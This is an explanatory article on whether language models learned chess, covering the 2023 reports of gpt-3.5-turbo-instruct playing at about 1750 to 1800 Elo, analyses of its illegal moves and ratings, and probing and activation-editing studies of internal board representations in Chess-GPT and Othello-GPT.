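# Did language models learn chess? The 2023 and 2024 claims about playing strength and internal boards

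## What was reported, and what people took it to mean

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its makers train it on a large body of writing and do not program in the rules of chess. In September 2023, users of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, found that it could play whole games of chess at about the strength of a good club player. That winter Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, trained far smaller models on chess game records and nothing else. A simple classifier could work out the position of the pieces from the numbers those models compute as they run. Karvonen was drawn to the subject partly by the OpenAI model's play, recalling in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that it "seemed almost magical".

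People often cited the two findings together as proof that large language models form world models, meaning internal representations of the situation a text describes. But the strong play and the internal board were found in different models. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's internals or check how much chess its training data contained. Karvonen's models could be inspected, but they were trained only on chess and played several hundred rating points worse. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) chose a small model on a narrow task because it is easier to study than large models, which are black boxes with private training data.

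### Playing from a list of moves

Portable Game Notation (PGN) is the standard text format for recording chess games. A PGN record starts with header lines for the players, their ratings and the result, then lists the moves, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", where "Nf3" means a knight moves to f3. *Playing chess with large language models* (Nicholas Carlini, 2023) explained how to use such a record to play a game with a model. The user gives the model the header and the moves so far, and takes its continuation as its move. After the opponent replies, the user adds both moves to the record and submits it all again.

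A person who plays this way is playing blindfold chess, hearing each move in notation and keeping the position in mind. Suppose that on move 30 a player wants to put a rook on d1. Whether the move is legal depends on where the rook stands, whether a piece blocks its path, and whether moving it would expose the king. None of that appears in the record, so the player has to work it out from the previous 29 moves. The program never receives the board either, but its task is a little easier because it gets the full list of moves every turn and doesn't have to remember them.

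The kind of model matters too. A completion model continues whatever text it is given, while a chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has had further training to answer messages in a conversation, often guided by human ratings of its answers (a technique the 2023 posts call RLHF). gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had also had some training to follow instructions, as Carlini noted, but it still continued plain text, so a user could give it a partial game record and get the next move. By November 2024 it was OpenAI's last remaining completion model, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2024).

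Playing strength is reported as an Elo rating, a number calculated from results against rated opponents. Only the difference between ratings matters. Under the standard formula, a player rated $R$ who meets an opponent rated $R_o$ should score on average $1/(1+10^{(R_o-R)/400})$, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 200 points lower about 24%. Ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable. Ratings on Lichess, the free site where many of these games took place, tend to be higher than official ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation.

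### September 2023

Grant Slatton had already tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest chat model, hoping for about 1000 Elo. Slatton gave it long instructions, descriptions of the board and prompts to reason step by step, but it still lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead. Another user advised dropping all of this and giving the model little more than a list of moves.

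Grant Slatton (2023) reported on 18 September that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct "can play chess around 1800 Elo". The prompt this time imitated the PGN record of a grandmaster game. The model played Stockfish, a very strong chess program that Lichess offers at weakened levels, and Slatton entered Stockfish's moves by hand. The model readily beat level 4, which Slatton put at 1700, and lost "respectably" to level 5, which Slatton put at 2000. It never attempted an illegal move.

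These games are too few to distinguish an 1800 player from one rated 1750 or 1900, since all three would usually beat the one opponent and lose to the other. The estimate also depends on the ratings attached to the two levels, which may be off. One of the first people to repeat the win over level 4 wrote that level's rating as "1700?".

Slatton also noticed that in the games the model lost, it could still predict the Stockfish move that punished its blunder. A completion model can do this because it continues the game record for either side. Slatton guessed that a small amount of search, letting the program check the reply before committing to a move, would raise its rating above 2000.

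Others reproduced the result within a day or so. One user had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and got the same figure of about 1800. That user also reported that 99.7% of some 8,000 moves were legal and that the longest game lasted 147 moves. Another user tried to confuse the model by playing awkward moves and giving pieces away. The model finished that game without an error, though it had made an illegal move late in the same user's previous, more ordinary game.

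These reports are more consistent than they may seem. If 0.3% of 8,000 moves were illegal, the model made about two dozen illegal moves, or one every seven or eight games. Someone who played three or four games could easily see none and conclude that the model made only legal moves.

The only comment from OpenAI came from Boris Power, a member of its technical staff, who had earlier written that the rating was around 1800 and that nothing had been published. Slatton took the figure to refer to GPT-4 and now believed it, reasoning that chat training had spoiled a skill the underlying model had.

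### From a result to an argument

On the Tuesday after Slatton's post, the economics blog Marginal Revolution wrote in *Tuesday assorted links* (2023) that "this version of GPT is teaching itself chess". Nothing in the games supported that wording. The model did not improve as it played, and whatever it had learned came from training, on data that OpenAI had not described.

Joel Eriksson also ran the model against Stockfish at a 1700 setting and shared the code. In a follow-up post, he used the result to call out Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, along with "others who claim LLMs are incapable of reasoning, and don't create world models". Mathieu Acher, a French computer scientist, quoted that post and disagreed with it, but he found the results intriguing and set out to reproduce them. In *Debunking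 the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) ran several hundred automated games, estimated the model's strength at about 1750 Elo, and found an illegal move in 16% of the games against Stockfish.

Carlini had long thought that language models could not do this, but had largely abandoned that view when writing on 22 September. After a few dozen games, many of which reached positions that had never occurred online, Carlini concluded that the model was somehow "maintaining a 'world model' of the chess board in its activations", the numbers a neural network computes inside its layers. Carlini had no access to those numbers and inferred this from the quality of the play. The model had made a few thousand moves without an illegal one. To avoid illegal moves, a player must know what check is, see whether a move would leave the king open to capture, and know when the rules permit castling.

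The same essay contains one of the better reasons for doubt. Because the same chess position can arise from many sequences of moves, Carlini could take puzzle positions from real games and use a program to construct other histories for them. These histories were legal but absurd, with players giving up queens for nothing. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when given them, whereas a conventional chess program would be unaffected by how the position arose. Carlini offered two explanations. The strange moves may have resembled the play of weak players, leading the model to continue the game as weak players would, since its task was to predict the text rather than to win. Or the moves may have disrupted its internal board representation. Only the second explanation would count against a world model, and the test could not distinguish between them.

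By October, people were stating the claim more firmly. On LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI, Chris_Leong (2023) had asked *What evidence is there of LLM's containing world models?* The user Hastings answered that GPT-3.5 plays at 1800, which is "terrifying and impossible without at least a chess world model". Hastings left out the model's full name, which was misleading because GPT-3.5 also existed as a chat model, and Acher had found that the chat version could hardly finish a legal game.

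People who took Hastings's side argued that a program could memorise common openings, but most games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. The list of moves is then useless until the program works out where the pieces are, so training should favour learning to do that. Another user in the LessWrong thread, jacob_cannell, made the same argument more generally, using geography as an example. A model could memorise which country lies south of Chad, and then the answer to every similar question, but it would be more efficient to learn roughly where countries are and compute the answers. On this view, a network that has to predict millions of chess games and cannot store them all ends up with an internal board, though perhaps an imperfect one, even if nobody designed it to have one.

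In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Marcus defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of things in the world, and gave as an example the explicit board that every traditional chess program keeps and updates after each move. Such a model, in Marcus's view, may leave out details but has to be trustworthy. Marcus argued that language models get through the opening on statistics and start to break the rules in the middle of the game because they never form a proper model of the board. *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* drew a similar conclusion from a game that ChatGPT wrote out, in which both players ignored a bishop that could be captured at no loss and Black then made an illegal move on move 14. The essay described ChatGPT's output as "hollow words" with little or no picture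 of the world behind them.

The two sides drew their evidence largely from different programs. Hastings and Carlini were impressed by a completion model, while the essay on hollow words was based on a ChatGPT game, and much of Marcus's case is also based on systems built for conversation. Both sides could therefore be right about much of what they dispute. The remaining disagreement is about three questions.

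### Three questions

Slatton saw no illegal moves, while Acher saw them in about one game in six, so judgments of reliability depend on the number of games played and on what counts as a failure. The source of the skill was also unclear. When someone in Slatton's thread asked how much chess the model had trained on, another user replied that nobody knew, but that it would be no surprise if the data included every professional game ever played. Another user pointed out that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months before. If OpenAI had deliberately trained the model on chess games, the result would be weaker evidence about what a language model learns from ordinary text. It would still leave open whether the model represented the board internally, since a network can form such a representation from data that somebody chose for it.

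Good play makes it plausible that a model represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, but cannot establish it. ChristianKl raised this objection in the LessWrong thread, replying that the argument from economy explains why models might develop world models but doesn't prove that any particular model uses one to answer. Settling the question requires access to the model's activations, to find the position in them, change it, and see whether the moves change to match. Karvonen could do this with the small chess-only models, but outsiders could not do it with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

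People also disagreed about how reliable a representation must be to count as one. 1a3orn, another user in that thread, thought that illegal moves from rare positions made the model's grasp of chess "pretty questionable". Daniel Paleka replied that he had lost a fast game the day before by making an illegal move, even with the board in front of him. A useful standard has to allow for some errors, since human players make them too, without excusing every error. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, observed that nobody has rigorously defined "world model". She suggested asking instead which questions an internal model can be used to answer, how easily the system can extract the answers, and how much the model helps in unfamiliar situations.

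## How well the model played, and where the skill came from

Slatton's estimate of 1800 came from a handful of games played by hand. For *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher automated the games and allowed himself $100 for OpenAI's fees. The money bought 878 games by four OpenAI models: 573 by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 179 by GPT-4, 73 by an older completion model called text-davinci-003, and 53 by the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. (The post's closing summary says 858, but its categories add up to 878.)

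The completion models received a PGN header for an imaginary world championship game in which Magnus Carlsen, rated 2885, has White against Ian Nepomniachtchi, followed by the moves so far. Chat models given the same text tended to offer explanations instead of a move, so Acher told them that they were grandmasters and sent each move as a message. Most of the games were against Stockfish, at skill levels with estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000. Others were against a program that picks legal moves at random, which plays very badly but creates positions that nobody would reach on purpose.

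### Why 16% and 0.3% are both right

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made an illegal move in 70 of its 439 games against Stockfish, or 16%. It made 23,066 moves across all 439 games, so those 70 were 0.3% of the total, the same rate another user had already reported. At that rate, the chance of an illegal move in a 52-move game is $1-0.997^{52}$, or roughly 15%.

In 53 of the 70 failures, the model wrote "1-0", which means that White has won, or the fragment "1-" instead of a move. The model was playing Black in all but one of the "1-0" games, so the output looks like a resignation, which the rules of chess allow. Acher had Stockfish analyse 48 of the final positions. White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, and the other four were unclear.

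The prompt may have encouraged this. Both headers that Acher printed already include the line "Result 1-0", so the record shows a White win before the first move. A program that continues text could then naturally write "1-0" once Black's position collapses. No "0-1" appears among the 70 failures, although the model also lost games as White and could have resigned those. It is therefore doubtful that the model was doing more than completing the record it had been given.

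Another six failures were pawn promotions that left out the new piece, such as "gxh8=" where "gxh8=Q" would have made a queen. Five were the beginnings of comments, which PGN files often contain between moves. The remaining six moves were impossible on the board. They occurred in 1.4% of games and made up about one move in 3,800. One of them came on move 174 of the longest game.

Acher describes eight such errors, apparently because he included two from a separate set of games with random openings. In three, the model moved a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. In three more, it moved a piece through another piece. In one of the other two, it captured a pawn with a pawn of the same colour, and in the last it moved a piece to a square that piece could not reach.

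Acher was unsure whether to repair the fixable outputs, since the test would then measure a corrected GPT, and he left them as failures. If the question is whether the model could play unaided in a tournament, 16% is the relevant figure, because a program there has to finish its moves properly. The type of failure matters more when asking whether the model keeps track of the board. Moving a queen through another piece is direct evidence that it doesn't, but writing "1-0" in a lost position is only weak evidence.

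The 16% also combines games played at two temperatures, 0 and 0.8. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of the next word, and at 0 the model almost always gives its most probable continuation. By Acher's counts, 41 of about 338 games failed at temperature 0, or 12%, and 29 of about 101 failed at 0.8, or 29%. These figures suggest that temperature affected legality more than Acher thought, since he considered the difference slight.

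### Working out the rating

The model scored 142 points, or 38.5%, in the 369 games without an illegal output. In FIDE's table for converting percentage scores to rating differences, 38% corresponds to 87 points below the opposition. Stockfish's rating in these games averaged about 1830, which puts the model at 1743. The standard formula gives about 1748. If the 70 games with an illegal output count as losses, the score drops to 142 out of 439, or 32.3%, and the rating to 1696.

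The first method, which counts only legal games, overstates the model's strength because it discards many games that the model was about to lose. The effect is clearest when we separate the results by colour. On legal games alone, the model seems much stronger with Black (1809) than with White (1725), which would be odd, since White has a small advantage in chess. When every game is counted, the order reverses, to 1671 with Black and 1715 with White.

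Acher's final estimate was 1750, plus or minus 50, at temperature 0. The two methods gave 1789 and 1742 at that temperature, and 1573 and 1519 at 0.8. Some people had suspected that including Carlsen's name in the prompt made the model play better, so Acher also tried a header with an invented tournament, scrambled names and lower ratings. The results were 1808 and 1752, so the name made no noticeable difference.

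Acher set the 50-point margin by judgment rather than by calculating a confidence interval. Chance alone would account for about 35 points either way in a sample of 369 games. The ratings for Stockfish's levels add an error that is harder to measure, because they were estimated for one version of the program and Acher's settings may not have matched it. He estimates that a player with a FIDE rating of 1750 would be in the top 15% of fast-game players on Lichess.

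No other model in the study came close. These are the results against Stockfish in *Debunking the Chessboard*:

| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal output | Rating, legal games only | Rating, failures as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1743 | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1371 | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 28 (93%) | none | none |
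| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 51 (98%) | none | none |

GPT-4's rating is a rough estimate because the model scored only 4.5 points in all. Its failures were also worse, since nearly all were ordinary moves that the position did not allow, even after Acher had added code to complete its promotions.

### Could it have been reciting games?

A model trained on enough chess might play fairly well by copying moves it had seen. Acher had earlier written about a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, trained on 3.5 million games. It played standard openings well but blundered soon afterwards, roughly as one would expect from a program that relies on familiar sequences.

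To test gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on unfamiliar positions, Acher started 73 games with ten random moves before the model and Stockfish took over. Even if that means only five moves by each side, there are about 69 trillion ways to play them. Few people would choose the random ones, so these games were very unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model still played legally to the end in 71 of them. In the other two, it attempted an illegal queen capture and an illegal bishop move, both real errors about the position.

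This contradicted an experiment Marcus had posted about, in which the models seemed to play badly after random opening moves. The post later disappeared, and Acher and the programmer Paul Calcraft could not reproduce the result when they looked into it.

The random-opening games can be used to measure how often the model made legal moves, but not how well it played. Ten random moves usually left one side with a clear advantage, so Acher did not calculate a rating from these games. Carlini's puzzles had tested the quality of the moves, and the model's success rate fell by about half when the moves leading up to the position were absurd. Copying whole games cannot explain how the model made legal moves in new positions, but it may still have played better when the record resembled the games it had learned from.

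The model had more trouble when the starting position changed. Fischer Random chess shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game begins. An early user who had reproduced Slatton's result tried this variant, and the model made an illegal move on move 2. The same thing happened from several other starting arrangements. The user didn't say how the prompt conveyed the arrangement, which matters because a bare list of moves leaves it out. After random opening moves, by contrast, the list is enough to work out the position. The simplest reading is that the model had learned to follow games from the usual starting position and could not readily apply that to another one, whereas a human player who knows how the pieces move would adjust at once.

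### Training data and chat training

OpenAI has not disclosed what chess data it used to train gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it has described some of GPT-4's. Willison pointed out an appendix in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper from December 2023, which says that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN. OpenAI kept only games between players rated 1800 or higher. The company may have used a similar collection for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, particularly because Willison wrote in November 2024 that no other company's model had shown any talent for chess.

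Training data cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 is the model documented to have trained on chess games, and it played several hundred Elo points worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher blamed chat training and called his results the first solid evidence that such training makes GPT worse at a well-defined task. The evidence is weaker than he claimed, because the two models also differ in size and probably in training data, and he had to prompt them differently. He also found that text-davinci-003 could not play, even though it had no chat training.

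In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested 13 models, including open ones from companies other than OpenAI. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), each received the same instruction to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move. The opponent was Stockfish at its lowest setting. Dynomight restricted the open models to legal moves, and gave OpenAI's models ten attempts before substituting a random legal move. Every model except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still did badly, so illegal moves were not their only problem. In an earlier test by Karvonen, illegal moves had accounted for many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

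LessWrong user rauno listed the explanations that Dynomight considered in *rauno's shortform*. Large models might learn chess and then lose it in instruction training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have seen more games, differences in network design might matter, or chess might have to compete with other training data. Rauno was surprised that other companies' models played hardly better without chat training than with it. This counts against chat training as the sole cause. A reader replied that Dynomight had prompted all the models as if they were assistants, which is not the normal way to test a model that only continues text.

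Dynomight then changed the prompts, and Willison reported that GPT-4o, a later chat model from OpenAI, came close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with two tricks. One was to include three examples, each giving a position's move list and a suitable reply. The other was to have the model repeat all the previous moves before giving its own. Willison thought the repetition helped the model reconstruct the state of the board. The repetition also puts the new move directly after an unbroken game record, as in a PGN file, so the benefit could come from restoring a familiar format.

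Three examples cannot teach chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill. Other results with chat models fit this. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put the ordinary chatbot at around 1000 Elo when prompted correctly, well above its reputation at the time. Researchers who trained the chat version of GPT-3.5 further on chess got much better results when they presented each game as a single block of notation than when they split it into alternating messages.

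The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's models learned chess from many game records, and that the chat format made the skill hard to elicit without necessarily removing it. This would explain why GPT-4o played better with better prompts. It would also explain why text-davinci-003 failed, if that model had seen fewer games.

### The suspicion of a hidden engine

Some readers had a simpler theory, that OpenAI had given the model special help with chess. One commenter on Dynomight's newsletter offered to "bet money" that OpenAI was cheating by having the model call a chess engine. The user swiftcoder, in the thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, suggested that OpenAI had treated chess as a benchmark worth winning, built in a special case for it, and not bothered to do the same for later models. Another user, scott_w, suspected that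 the model recognised a chess game and passed it to an engine, and would not have been impressed if it did.

The model's errors make it unlikely that a chess engine was choosing its moves. Engines generate legal moves by rule, so they don't send a queen through another piece, leave a promotion unfinished, or break off to start a comment. The effect of temperature is stronger evidence. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 lowered the model's rating by more than 200 points, as one would expect if the moves came from the model's own word probabilities. A separate engine's moves would not get worse because the language model had become more random. The strange histories in Carlini's puzzles would not have affected an engine's play either.

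OpenAI could still have used an engine that it deliberately weakened and programmed to make occasional mistakes, but it is hard to see why the company would go to such trouble for a minor model that it hardly advertised. The other half of swiftcoder's suggestion, that OpenAI deliberately gave the model extra chess training, may well be true, but we can't tell from the model's errors.

### Later models

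General models have since improved at many things much faster than at chess. *LLM Chess* (2025) introduced a benchmark that covers more than 50 models. Only the strongest reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, could consistently beat a player that moves at random. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of 758. In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Maxim Saplin wrote in September 2025 that the newest reasoning models, such as GPT-5, could beat an average player on chess.com. In July 2026, gemini-3.1-pro-preview ranked first on ChessBench, a separate benchmark, with a rating of 1149. Stronger general models have come out since then.

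These numbers are not on the same scale as Acher's 1750, so they don't show that chess ability has collapsed since 2023. Saplin's ratings come from games against another engine, Komodo Dragon, whose own rating belongs to chess.com's pool of players, and they involve extrapolation. Acher's depend on estimates for Stockfish. The tasks also differ, because *LLM Chess* lets a model ask for the legal moves, whereas Acher supplied only the game record. Dynomight found that listing the legal moves made play worse.

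Results against the weakest opponent, a program that moves at random, show how much the set-up matters. Acher's GPT-4 scored 58.5 points in the 59 games it finished legally against a random mover, while most of the models in *LLM Chess* could not reliably beat one. The gap of nearly a thousand points between o3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is larger than differences between rating pools usually produce, so o3 probably did play worse under the conditions it faced. Measuring how much of the gap is due to the models would require running both against the same opponents, with the same prompt and the same penalty for illegal moves. Even within Acher's study, one model's rating ranged from 1519 to 1808, depending on the temperature, the header and the treatment of failed games.

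## The case that a board is represented inside

Karvonen's experiment grew out of work on Othello, a game in which each new disc flips any line of enemy discs trapped between it and another disc of the same colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT, on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Li's team could read the position of the discs from its activations. When they edited the activations to match a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position, even when no real game could have reached it.

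A program generated the training games by picking legal moves at random. The same methods gave poor results on another model, which Li's team had trained on games between people. This mattered for drawing conclusions about language, because people don't write by picking at random from everything the grammar allows. Karvonen made the same point about computer code. Perhaps a network forms an internal board only if it trains on random games that cover every kind of position. Karvonen suspected instead that 132,921 human games were too few. Chess players have put billions of games online, so it was possible to try again with 120 times as many games as before.

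### Training Chess-GPT

Karvonen trained two models on 16 million games from Lichess. The smaller had 8 layers and 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million. Both took in PGN text one character at a time and learned to predict the next character. Training the larger one took 38 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

About 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal, so a game of 52 moves, the average length in Acher's tests, would have about a 10% chance of containing an illegal one. The larger model scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen put at about 1300 Elo, and the smaller model scored 46%. By the standard Elo formula, 64% corresponds to a rating of about 1400, well below the 1750 to 1800 reported for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

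Karvonen had the training data and could check directly whether the model was copying games. In a random sample of 100 of the model's games, every one had diverged from all the training games by turn 10, so the model was choosing legal moves in games it had never seen. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that a transformer trained on chess moves could do this and could indicate where pieces stood when prompted in chess notation. Karvonen looked for the board in the model's activations.

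### Reading the position with a probe

After each layer, the model's activations for the current character form a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe uses them to predict what is on one square. There are 13 possibilities: the square is empty, or it holds one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. For each possibility, the probe multiplies the 512 activations by 512 weights of its own and adds up the results. It then converts the 13 totals into probabilities that sum to 1, using a standard function called softmax. For square $i$ and layer $l$, Karvonen writes this as

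$$P_{i,l} = \text{Softmax}(A_l \cdot W_{i,l})$$

where $A_l$ is the list of activations and $W_{i,l}$ is the table of 512 × 13 weights. Karvonen fitted the weights on 10,000 games that the model had not trained on, leaving the model itself unchanged, and tested them on another 10,000.

The probe is deliberately simple. It only adds up weighted numbers, which is not enough to replay a game of chess, so if it gets the position right, the model must already have done most of the computation. Li's team had needed a more powerful probe, a small neural network, and this left some doubt about whether the model or the probe was working out the board.

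Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the choice of labels had limited the accuracy of linear probes. A linear probe trained to classify Othello squares as black, white or empty was right about 75% of the time. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The model predicts moves for both players, and it can use the same calculation for each if it records which player owns a disc relative to the player to move, instead of the disc's colour. Karvonen followed this approach by fitting one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's.

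The best probe on the larger chess model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% on a network of the same size with random weights. A probe can score well even on an untrained network because at least half the squares are always empty, many pieces spend much of the game where they started, and random weights still preserve some information about the input. Training the model cut the probe's error rate from about 25% to 0.4%, which is a better measure of what the model had learned than the 99.6% alone.

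### How many whole boards are right?

Accuracy per square makes the result look better than it is, since one misplaced bishop can make a move illegal. If errors on different squares were independent, the probe would get all 64 squares right in $0.996^{64}$, or about 77%, of positions. Karvonen's first post reported 99.2% per square, which would give 60%.

The errors are probably not independent. If the probe puts a knight on the wrong square, for instance, it is likely to get two squares wrong at once, and when errors cluster on fewer boards, more boards are entirely correct. An accuracy of 99.6% means 0.26 wrong squares per board on average, so even if no board has more than one error, 74% of boards must be entirely correct. That is the minimum for any pattern of errors. For the earlier figure of 99.2%, the minimum is 49%.

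Empty squares could hide poor results on the pieces, so Karvonen also gave F1 scores for each type of piece. An F1 score combines the share of the probe's "knights" that are really knights with the share of real knights it finds, and 1 is perfect. For the larger model, the scores ranged from 0.983 for the opponent's king to 0.998 for several of the player's own pieces. For the untrained network, the scores for pieces ranged from 0.47 to 0.67.

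These scores still include pieces that have not moved, which are easy to place. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen et al., 2024) excludes both blank squares and pieces on their starting squares. The F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, so easy squares don't account for the high score.

In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) measured accuracy on whole positions, including castling rights and move counters. They trained their networks on the correct positions, so the results show what networks of roughly 40 million parameters can compute, but not what a network learns from predicting moves. All four designs tested at that size, including a transformer, got at least 99.95% of positions from human games completely right. On random games of the same length, accuracy fell to between 96.6% and 99.0%. On full-length random games, which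 are longer, the best network got only about 80% right. Karvonen's probe results come from human games, so they may likewise overstate how well Chess-GPT follows unusual games.

### Deleting a pawn

A probe may find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Karvonen edited the board state represented in the model's activations and checked whether its moves changed.

Suppose the model's most likely move is to advance a pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 has 512 weights for "my pawn", and Karvonen subtracted a multiple of these from the model's activations at several layers, so that the activations no longer indicated a pawn on c2. The game record stayed the same. Karvonen then drew five moves from the edited model and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn. Karvonen deleted the piece that the model was about to move because most moves would have stayed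 legal without some other piece, which would have made the test too easy.

Over 5,000 positions, the larger model's moves were legal at these rates:

| Model | On the original board | On the board with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unedited model did badly on the altered board mainly because it kept moving the missing piece. The edited model's moves were legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the altered board than on the original, so at least 6.6% of them must have been legal only with the piece gone. One such move would be a queen moving to the square where the pawn still stood in the real game. An edit that only discouraged moves from c2, without changing an internal board, would not explain these moves.

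The edit was crude, however. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen showed one case where the deleted pawn disappeared but the other white pawns also became less distinct. About 8% of moves were still illegal on the altered board. Karvonen reduced this to about 2% by trying different edit strengths for each position until the moves were legal, but that figure is a best case rather than a fair test because the legality of the moves was used to choose the edit.

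The results also depended on which layer was edited. On the smaller model, editing layer 5 of 8 alone gave 85.5% legal moves, while editing layer 8 alone gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% with no edit. The probe was most accurate at layer 6. This fits a model that computes the board in its middle layers and has largely finished using it by the last one. Editing layer 1 alone cut legal moves to 7.7%, so a large change in the wrong layer can break the model.

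### A second team's results

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran a similar test on their own 12-layer model, trained on 94 million Lichess games. They measured how much of the model's probability went to legal moves. When they removed a piece from the board but left the activations unchanged, the share was 41%. Editing the activations as well raised it to 88%.

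They also tried adding a random list of numbers of the same overall size. The model's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just on disturbing the model. In another example, after 1. e4 d5, the model gave a 76% probability to capturing the d5 pawn. Davis and colleagues edited the activations as if Black had played 1... e5, which blocks White's e4 pawn. The model then gave moving that pawn almost no probability and preferred to move the d2 pawn. They had edited only Black's pawns, yet the prediction for a white pawn changed as the rules require. It is a single example, but a board representation explains it more naturally than a separate habit for each piece.

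Their probes were less accurate than Karvonen's, identifying 95% of squares correctly, or about three errors per board. This may be partly because they were fitted to the last few steps of each game, when fewer pieces are on their starting squares. The model still played legal moves 99.9% of the time. Either its activations held more information about the board than the probes could read, or finding a legal move didn't require the whole board.

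Some doubt that such edits reveal how the moves are chosen. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), Balogh and Jelasity found signs of only a weak causal link.

### Playing to the level of the game

Karvonen also found that Chess-GPT estimates how strong the players are. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Estimating skill should help a model predict human moves, because weak and strong players choose different ones.

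This may explain why the larger model's score against Stockfish's lowest level fell from about 70% to 17% when Karvonen started games with 20 random moves. The model may have been imitating weak players rather than struggling with unfamiliar positions. Carlini had suggested the same explanation for why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did worse on puzzles with absurd histories. The skill probe put 99.4% of the games with random openings in the low-rated group.

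To test this, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the resulting "skill vector" to the model's activations raised its score after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, it raised the score only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen thought there was less room for improvement there because the model was already stronger than the average player in its training games, who was rated 1690. Subtracting the vector cut the score from the normal starting position to 11.9%.

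So at least part of the drop came from imitating weak play, not from losing track of the pieces. Karvonen could not say whether the rest came from a poor grasp of unusual positions or from the crude edit. Chess-GPT shows that a next-move predictor can imitate weak play, which makes Carlini's explanation of the puzzle results more plausible.

### How a transformer works out the board

A transformer of this kind has to work out each position afresh from the list of moves, because it can't keep updating a stored board over a whole game as an ordinary chess program does. When it processes a new move, each layer can use only what lower layers computed for the earlier moves. If the board is complete at layer 6, the next move can't use it until layer 7, and after a few moves the model runs out of layers. A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* makes this point, and Nanda and colleagues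 note that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as the game has moves.

A model can work out the position without replaying the game. In chess, the last move to a square usually tells you what is there, unless the piece has since left. PGN makes departures harder to follow, because "Nf3" gives the knight's destination but not its starting square. In Othello, a square stays occupied once someone has played on it, and Nanda and colleagues found that the model's first layer identifies the empty squares by collecting the moves played so far. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposed an algorithm by which a small transformer trained on PGN computes the chess position.

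Other studies suggest that the internal board has some structure beyond a separate code for every piece on every square. For example, Davis and colleagues could approximate the direction for a white knight by adding the directions for "white" and "knight". *MetaOthello* (2026) describes models trained on more than one version of Othello's rules. Edits based on a probe for one version worked almost as well on the other, so the models seem to use much the same board for both. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) likewise treats squares and colours as distinct parts of Othello-GPT's code.

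Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of an Othello game, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the complete board right. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions, so it was still using the board, but it seemed to have simpler methods as well. Late in the game most squares are full, and a few facts about the neighbouring discs may be enough to tell whether a move is legal.

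### What this says about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

There is good evidence that training Chess-GPT to predict the next character produced an approximate internal board, and that changing this board changes the model's moves. The training games were played by people, so the Othello result did not depend on random play. This evidence refutes the strong claim that predicting text can teach a network only surface patterns.

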